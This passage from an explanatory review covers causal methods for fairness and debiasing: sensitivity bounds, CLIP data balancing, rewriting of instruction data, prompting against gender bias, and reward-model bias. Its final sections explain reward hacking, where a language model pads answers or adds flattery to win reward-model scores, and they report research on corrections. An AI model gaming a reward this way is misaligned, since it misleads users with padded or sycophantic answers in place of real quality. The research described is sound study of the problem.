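A compound shift is a change that affects several parts of the graph at once, and it can have a single source. For instance, a new imaging device may produce different images and also be used on a different set of patients.

The test shows where two datasets differ, but not always why. An arrow from E to the diagnosis could mean that a condition is more common in Colombia or that doctors there label it differently. A developer would need to find out which before choosing a correction.

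The second case was a model that uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether they will stay for more than three days. The researchers trained it on patients from a Boston hospital's general units and tested it on patients from the hospital's cardiac units. The accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but the model was less accurate for different age groups in each. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the groups with lower accuracy in the general units and among those with higher accuracy in the cardiac units.

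They then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds by age in the general units.

| Gap between age groups | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before adjustment | 7 points | About 7 points |
| Accuracy, after adjustment | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |
| Equalized odds, before adjustment | Similar to cardiac units | 0.05 |
| Equalized odds, after adjustment | 0.00001 | 0.16 |

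The correction worked where the developer could check it but made matters worse elsewhere. The reversed pattern for middle-aged patients probably explains part of this, because an adjustment that helps a group in one unit can overcompensate in another. Enforcing demographic parity in the general units did not help in the cardiac units either.

The test found that the type of unit affected patients' age and sex, their other illnesses and their treatments. It found no significant direct effect on laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay, but it can miss differences in small or noisy samples. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that the reason for admission, which the model did not have, influenced all of these variables.

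### When fairness carries over

The graph also shows when a fairness result should hold in a new place. A model's demographic parity gap stays the same if

X ⊥ E | A,

meaning that each group's inputs have the same distribution in both places. Its equalized odds gap stays the same if

X ⊥ E | A, Y,

which requires this only among people with the same group and label. A new camera can violate both conditions. A change in how common a disease is can violate the first without affecting the second, provided the disease looks the same in both places.

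When only one thing changes, the correction is sometimes simple. If only the mix of ages changes, a model that satisfies equalized odds in an anti-causal task can remain fair in the new place. If only disease rates change, a developer can estimate the new rates from unlabeled images and reweight the training data. These methods lose their guarantees when several things change together. A developer could then use only inputs that meet the conditions above, but there may be none left.

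Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data early from the places where a model is likely to be used. A hospital can also run the model without showing doctors its predictions, check the results, and retrain it on local data if necessary. If the model works poorly for one group, it may do less harm outlining lesions for a doctor to examine than making diagnoses.

### Inferring an attribute's type

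Data from several domains, such as reviews from different websites, can also help identify the type of an unwanted attribute. The domain affects how the attribute is distributed, and the attribute's type determines the right constraint in a causal task. According to Kaur and colleagues, a developer can test directly whether the attribute is independent of the label. If it isn't, two more tests can sometimes distinguish the three remaining types.

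| Type of attribute | Path from the domain | Y independent of E given A? | X independent of E given A and Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | E → A → S ← Y | Yes | Yes |
| Causal | E → A ← Y ← core | No | Yes |
| Confounded | E → A ← common cause → Y ← core | No | No |

Conditioning on A blocks the path for a selected attribute but opens the paths for causal and confounded attributes, because A is a collider on both. Conditioning on Y as well blocks the path for a causal attribute but leaves the path for a confounded attribute open, because Y is a collider on that path.

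Suppose two websites add a badge to reviews after readers mark them as helpful. The first site gives the badge to 90% of helpful reviews and 10% of the others, and the second gives it to 80% and 20%. Half of the reviews on each site are helpful. Among reviews with a badge, 90% are helpful on the first site and 80% on the second, so the badge is not a selected attribute. Among helpful reviews with a badge, 70% are detailed on both sites. The badge is therefore a causal attribute, meaning an effect of the label.

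A confounded attribute can be much harder to detect. In the earlier example, positive reviews attracted generous readers, and 67% of the helpful positive reviews were detailed. On a second site with no link between sentiment and generosity, the figure would be 70%. A developer would need roughly 3,000 helpful positive reviews from each site to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

The tests also rely on strong conditions. The developer must have recorded every relevant attribute, and all the attributes associated with the label must be of the same type. The core features must also have the same distribution in every domain, which fails if, for example, one hospital's patients have more advanced disease. The domain is then directly linked to the core features, so the answer to both questions in the table is "no" for every attribute, and each one looks confounded whatever its type.

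This mistake could make a model less accurate. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment with photographs of toys, the domains contained different toys, so the tests would have wrongly classified lighting as confounded. A model trained with the constraint for confounded attributes was about 9 points less accurate than one trained with the correct constraint.

Kaur and colleagues conclude that people generally have to specify the type, though they argue that this is easier than drawing the whole causal graph. Their scheme also assumes correct labels, so it can't show whether the skin clinic missed cancers. Researchers can also work backwards from failed corrections, as in the experiment on blond hair in celebrity photographs, but this gives only tentative answers.

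### How much bias would change the conclusion?

A developer who can't identify the bias can still calculate how much it could affect a fairness measure. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) uses sensitivity analysis to find the highest and lowest values the measure could take if the data contained a given amount of bias.

The cancer classifier in the first section caught 80% of recorded cancers in both groups of 100 patients. If up to 5% of the 200 labels (10 labels) are wrong, the possible gap between the groups' true detection rates depends on what else the developer assumes.

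| Assumption about the wrong labels | Largest possible gap in the share of cancers caught |
|---|---|
| Any label could be wrong | 29 points |
| Only healthy labels could be wrong | 27 points |
| Only healthy labels could be wrong, and the clinic missed cancers at random within each group | 0 points |

The gap is 27 points if all 10 errors are unflagged cancer patients in the second group, because the classifier then catches 16 of that group's 30 cancers, or 53%, compared with 80% in the first group. Cancers missed at random would not change the share caught, so the gap would stay at zero apart from sampling error.

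The method of Fawkes and colleagues automates this kind of calculation. The user draws a causal graph, sets a limit on the bias and adds any other assumptions. A computer searches for the largest and smallest values the fairness measure can take across all causal models that fit the assumptions and the recorded data. The method needs each person's group, label and prediction, but not the predictive model's inputs. Its bounds are valid even if the search stops before finding the exact values.

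The method applies to three kinds of bias, including wrong labels and selection. For wrong labels, the user sets a maximum for the share of people whose recorded label differs from the true one. For selection, the user sets a maximum for the share of the population missing from the data.

The third kind of bias comes from an organisation's other policies. For example, if a bank charges one group higher interest, people in that group become more likely to default. The bank's records may then seem to justify rejecting more of them, even though the higher interest caused part of the difference in default rates. For this kind of bias, the user limits the policy's average effect on the outcome.

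To check the method, Fawkes and colleagues reproduced earlier results for a model trained on the COMPAS reoffending data. The earlier analysis assumed that every recorded reoffence was real but that some reoffences went unrecorded. Under the same assumption, their bounds matched the earlier ones. When they assumed instead that the only errors were false records of reoffending, the bounds changed considerably.

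Fawkes and colleagues also found that assuming errors were unrelated to a person's other characteristics could remove all uncertainty about some error rates. That assumption is doubtful for COMPAS, since police do not patrol all neighborhoods equally. They warn that unrealistic assumptions can create a false sense of security. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others one at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

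Small biases can overturn a conclusion. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on the Adult income data to satisfy equalized odds, then allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The upper bound on the equalized odds gap rose to its maximum possible value, so the data could no longer rule out the most extreme unfairness on that measure.

If a group has few positive cases, a small share of wrong labels in the dataset can affect all of them. For example, if a group makes up a third of a dataset and 10% of its members have the outcome, its positive cases are only 3.3% of the data, so errors in 5% of all labels could affect every one of them.

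The researchers then compared fairness measures across 14 standard datasets, using three types of model. They judged that every dataset had at least one of the three biases and that about 60% had all three. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, because it compares the shares of people who get a positive prediction, without using labels. Equalized odds was less robust, and measures that compare how often predictions are correct, such as the share of flagged patients who have cancer, were the least robust.

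However, robustness indicates only how far to trust a measure's value, so it is not a reason to choose demographic parity.

The bounds also describe worst cases, which occur only if the errors fall in a particular pattern, so a wide range does not mean that a classifier is probably unfair. A developer can narrow the range by checking the cases that matter most, which in the cancer example include the second group's 72 unflagged patients with healthy labels. If re-examining all of them found only two cancers, the classifier would have caught 16 of 22, or 73%, and errors among those patients could no longer produce the 27-point gap.

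## Do these rules hold for language and image-text models?

The corrections described so far mostly assume a dataset with one column for the group and another for the label. Data scraped from the web rarely have either. A captioned photograph may show a woman at work, but nobody has recorded her gender or her occupation. The finished model has no single task, so many attributes matter at once. Many language models are also later trained on people's ratings of their answers, and the raters have their own biases. Causal graphs still apply, but the developer has to guess more of the variables in them.

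### Balancing images and captions

CLIP models learn from images paired with captions. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for the caption, and training makes the lists similar for matching pairs. The model can then classify a photograph by comparing it with captions such as "nurse". In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained over 150 models, most on a billion pairs each, to test what balancing such data achieves.

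They first had to infer perceived gender and occupation, using a classifier for the images and a keyword search for the captions. They kept the two sources separate because merging them can hide a link between gender and occupation. Suppose the classifier detects an occupation in two of four pictures of women and none of four pictures of men, but the captions mention it for two of the men. The merged rate is 50% for both women and men, even though the classifier detected the occupation only in pictures of women.

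Inferred attributes can also be wrong. The paper cites the example of a classifier that might mistake a female astronaut for a "housewife in an orange jumpsuit". If such mistakes are more common for one gender, balancing the inferred occupations will not balance the real ones.

Their method gives each pair a weight q so that, averaged over the dataset,

q · (A − π) = 0 and q · (A − π) · Y = 0.

Here A is 1 if the pair shows the group, Y is 1 if it shows the occupation, and π is the group's target share. The first condition sets the group's share, and the second removes the link between the group and the occupation. The researchers used the weights as probabilities of keeping each pair and kept about 90% of the data.

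Removing this link may not be enough. Even if men and women appear equally often in pictures of pilots, a cockpit looks like a machine, and other pictures may link machines with men. This indirect link resembles the second confounder that made balancing fail in the digit experiment. The researchers therefore asked a language model for objects that might connect gender with occupation. In some datasets, they also balanced gender against the 42 objects it suggested, such as briefcases and microscopes.

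Balancing reduced both the tendency to favor "man" over "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of gender and the association between gender and occupation. Adding the 42 objects often reduced the first bias further but made the second worse, probably because the method could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The list may also have been incomplete, and the paper warns that balancing only some of the relevant objects can strengthen an association. This result is discouraging for data with several confounders, because Schrouff and colleagues suggest this kind of correction for such data.

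Using balanced data for only the last 10% of training largely removed the tendency to favor one gender. This brief correction was less effective against the association between gender and occupation, which depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether that data came first or last.

The researchers also trained a newer design, SigLIP, on ten billion pairs, after discarding captions that matched their images poorly. To measure its bias, they showed it a man and a woman and asked which had a given occupation. The first three rows of the table show the difference between how often it chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

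| Test | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, FairFace photographs | 38.8 points | 29.9 points |
| Gender gap, UTKFace photographs | 38.2 points | 33.7 points |
| Gender gap, MIAP photographs | 28.4 points | 20.5 points |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Finding a COCO picture's caption in five tries | 86.0% | 87.1% |

A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time. After balancing, it still chose that gender 65% of the time, so most of the association remained.

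Quality improved slightly here, but in the earlier models balancing improved classification and worsened the matching of pictures with captions. The researchers traced both effects to the loss of people from the data, since balancing had removed about a quarter of the adults that an object detector found. ImageNet contains few pictures of people, whereas about 40% of COCO pictures have captions that mention them. Dropping pictures of people at random reproduced both effects. All these models were small, with at most about 100 million parameters in each network, and none generated images or text.

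### Rewriting the data instead of reweighting it

Weights can only reuse examples that a dataset already contains. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, rewrite examples instead. They work on instruction tuning, the stage at which a language model learns from sample questions and answers. Their method:

1. trains a model on the original data and searches automatically for features that bias its answers;
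2. counts how often each feature occurs with each answer;
3. has a language model rewrite just enough examples to even out the counts;
4. trains a new model on the result.

For example, if words such as "not" are more common in negative film reviews, the method adds them to some positive ones, perhaps by changing "remembering" to "cannot forget". The aim is

P(Y | A) = P(Y),

where A is the biased feature and Y the answer. This is the same independence that joint balancing creates.

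The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The inference task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Test | Llama, original | Llama, rewritten | Gemma, original | Gemma, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, like the training data | 84.3% | 83.8% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| Inference, another dataset | 71.2% | 75.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
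| Inference, known shortcuts removed | 69.4% | 72.3% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| Paraphrase, like the training data | 86.3% | 85.7% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Paraphrase, known shortcuts removed | 62.2% | 65.3% | 57.1% | 60.5% |
| Film reviews, another dataset | 95.4% | 95.5% | 95.4% | 95.7% |

One would expect removing a spurious correlation to lower accuracy slightly on familiar data and raise it more elsewhere. The gains in sentiment were negligible, perhaps because accuracy was already high.

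Balancing by rewriting can still fail in the known ways. In the earlier example of review helpfulness, 120 of 200 positive reviews and 80 of 200 negative ones were helpful, and half of the reviews of each sentiment were detailed. The smallest rewrite that evens out the counts makes 20 helpful positive reviews negative and 20 unhelpful negative reviews positive. Most of the first 20 are detailed and most of the second 20 are brief, so 47% of positive reviews and 53% of negative ones end up detailed, almost the same distortion that weighting produced. Choosing each review's sentiment by coin toss and rewriting the reviews that don't match would avoid this, but it would require rewriting about half of the data.

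The method can also miss a second confounder if its search does not find that feature. It might also create a new confounder. If the language model rewrites mostly positive reviews, its phrasing could become a sign of a positive review.

Mixed features are less of a problem here. A model needs the word "not" to understand "not good", and it can still learn what the word means in combination with others after rewriting. If A were a person's race, the developer might want to prevent exactly this remaining use of the feature.

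### Prompts that block a causal path

People who use a closed model can't change its data or its parameters, but they can change the prompt. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Fairness*, design prompts from a causal graph. They attribute the link between gender and occupation to selection:

gender → S ← occupation.

On this view, stereotypes influence which combinations of gender and occupation people write about, and so which ones enter the training text. Gender could also produce the same association by directly affecting which occupations people choose, but the prompts do not depend on which explanation is right.

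Suppose a sentence says that a driver gave a teacher a lift and then "she" had an accident. The driver more likely had the accident, but a model may choose the teacher because of the pronoun. In the graph, gender can influence the answer through its link with occupation, which affects how the model represents the facts, or through the gendered wording itself.

| Prompt | Link it should break |
|---|---|
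| State which version of events is more likely, with the pronoun replaced by each occupation | Gender and the facts |
| State that men and women are equally common in both occupations | Gender and occupation |
| Tell the model not to use gender | Gender and the gendered wording |

Li and colleagues present a theorem that the answer is independent of gender if all three prompts fully succeed. The proof shows only that the facts and the wording are each independent of gender, but the two together could still reveal it. For example, a coin toss doesn't reveal a person's gender, and neither does a record of whether the toss matched their gender, coded as heads or tails, but anyone who has both can work it out. The theorem therefore needs a stronger assumption, and even then it can't show whether a real model follows the prompts.

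The experiments are more informative. Li and colleagues used WinoBias, a set of sentences like the one about the driver. In each sentence, the pronoun either fits or contradicts a stereotype. They first asked the model which gender-free version was more likely, then put its answer and the statement about equal numbers before the original question. The table gives accuracy on the sentences that require knowledge of the world.

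| Model | Against stereotype, no correction | With stereotype, no correction | Against stereotype, corrected | With stereotype, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.0% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 94.0% | 72.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 2 | 67.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 98.0% | 94.6% | 96.7% |

The gap shrank for every model, but for Claude 2 this was mostly because it did worse on the stereotypical sentences. Its accuracy fell 17 points on those and rose less than 7 on the others, so its average fell from about 80% to 75%. GPT-4's average rose from 90% to 96%.

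A further test on GPT-4 tried the two prompts separately and together. The researchers counted the sentences that went against the stereotype and for which the model answered the gender-free question correctly but the original one wrongly. This happened for 27% of sentences with no correction, 26% with only the statement about equal numbers, 5% with only the gender-free answer, and 2% with both. Making the model work out the facts first therefore reduced these errors much more than telling it to imagine balanced data.

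On a second benchmark, which covers nine social categories, combining the gender-free approach with an instruction to ignore the category raised GPT-4's accuracy on questions about socio-economic status from 68% to 98%. These questions all contained enough information to determine the answer, so the test does not show how a model responds when that information is missing.

All four models are now several generations old, so we can't tell from these results whether such prompts still help. Newer models may have less bias for them to correct, since the uncorrected gap fell from 36 points for GPT-3 to 15 for GPT-4. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the model's written reasoning as a mediator between prompt and answer. As with the mediator in causal bootstrapping, the correction is exact only if the reasoning carries the whole effect.

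### Removing chosen effects from generated text

A request for text may involve several outcomes at once. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) describes an analyst who wants stories about fictional job applicants. The analyst supplies age and sex, and the model supplies education, employment and salary. Sex should not directly affect employment or salary, but the analyst decides to keep any effect that passes through education.

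This method applies path-specific fairness to text. It estimates the relationships between the attributes from population data, removes the chosen effects, and draws new attributes from the adjusted population. The language model then writes a story based on them.

The same procedure works in reverse. Suppose half the people of a certain age and education are women, and 80% of the men and 60% of the women have jobs. A model predicting the sex of employed applicants from this group would output "male" 57% of the time if it matched the population. In the adjusted population, employment no longer depends directly on sex, so the figure would be 50%.

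Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models, in three settings based on real population data and one with synthetic data. Their formal guarantee covers the removal of all discriminatory effects and depends on the causal graph being correct. The method leaves the language model itself unchanged, so requests that bypass the method get no protection.

### Bias in human ratings

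Developers often train language models on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers the first answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores.

If raters unconsciously add half a point for every extra 100 words, an answer that is one point worse but 200 words longer will win half of its comparisons. A reward model that reproduces these choices rewards the language model as much for 200 words of padding as for a real improvement of one point. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking.

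Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, draw a graph for this problem. With A as length or flattery, Y* as an answer's true quality and Y as the recorded preference, its main paths are

core → Y* → Y ← A.

This is an annotation disparity, so, as in the skin clinic, the score should be independent of A. The researchers sort answers into bins by length or another attribute, then enforce independence with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty. They also tried comparing preferred answers only with other preferred answers, and rejected answers only with other rejected answers, which corresponds to equalized odds.

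In their flattery test, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer 80% of the time and to the rejected one 20% of the time. They then trained language models on the resulting scores and sampled 50 answers to each test question.

| Reward model | Questions for which all 50 answers contained the phrase |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Penalty on all answers together | 62.6% |
| Penalty within preferred and rejected answers | 19.8% |

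The second penalty does not follow from the paper's graph, but the way the dataset was built explains why that penalty performed better. The researchers placed the phrase according to the label, so flattery in this dataset is an effect of the preference, not a cause of it. The helpfulness badge in the earlier example had the same structure, and equalized odds was the right correction there too.

Neither penalty was best in every test. In a test on film reviews, the researchers had linked positive reviews to topics such as music. For reviews that mentioned the linked topic, average accuracy was 74% with the ordinary reward model, 88% with the overall penalty and 58% with the penalty within labels, which is not far above guessing. On shoe reviews, the penalty within labels was more accurate than the overall penalty.

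They also measured how much race, gender and age affected answers to questions such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.058 with the overall penalty and 0.084 with the penalty within labels. But the penalty within labels increased the effect of gender on questions about implicit bias from 0.181 to 0.264.

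Length is a harder case than an added phrase, because a longer answer may be more complete. Making scores independent of length would then penalise some good answers, just as demographic parity causes errors when true disease rates differ.

### Corrections that do not name the bias

A developer may not know which features the raters reward by mistake. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part. Only the causal part determines the score, and training limits how much information it can hold. An adversary tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part, and the model learns to prevent this.

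They tested the method by adding a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. An ordinary reward model trained on these data was 11.4 points less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on unaltered data. With the new method, the loss was only 1.7 points. Training language models with the new method's scores also raised their accuracy on familiar types of mathematics problem from 67.8% to 74.0%. A rival method without the causal split reached 72.5%, so most of the gain did not depend on the split.

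The training can't guarantee that the part labeled "causal" is causal. If length predicts the raters' choices, the adversary pushes it out of the non-causal part, and it most easily ends up in the part that determines the score. The limit on information may remove weak or redundant signals, which could explain the good results. But the preferences alone don't show that length is a mistake, as in the "no fair lunch" argument.

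Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, bring in outside information instead. They ask a language model which qualities matter for an answer, such as accuracy and relevance, and then add two kinds of training pair:

- an answer and a rewritten version that is better or worse in one of these qualities, with the better one labeled as preferred;
- two answers attached to an unrelated question, labeled as a tie.

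The first kind teaches the reward model what should affect the score. The second discourages it from rewarding length or style when neither answer is relevant. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the method raised average accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points and accuracy on safety questions by up to 13.2 points.

Wang and colleagues used a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues used 2024 models with 7 billion, so their results may not carry over to today's much larger systems. In the approach of Srivastava and colleagues, a language model lists the qualities and rewrites the answers. If that model also mistakes length for thoroughness, the reward model can learn the same bias from the new pairs, whatever the size of the models.
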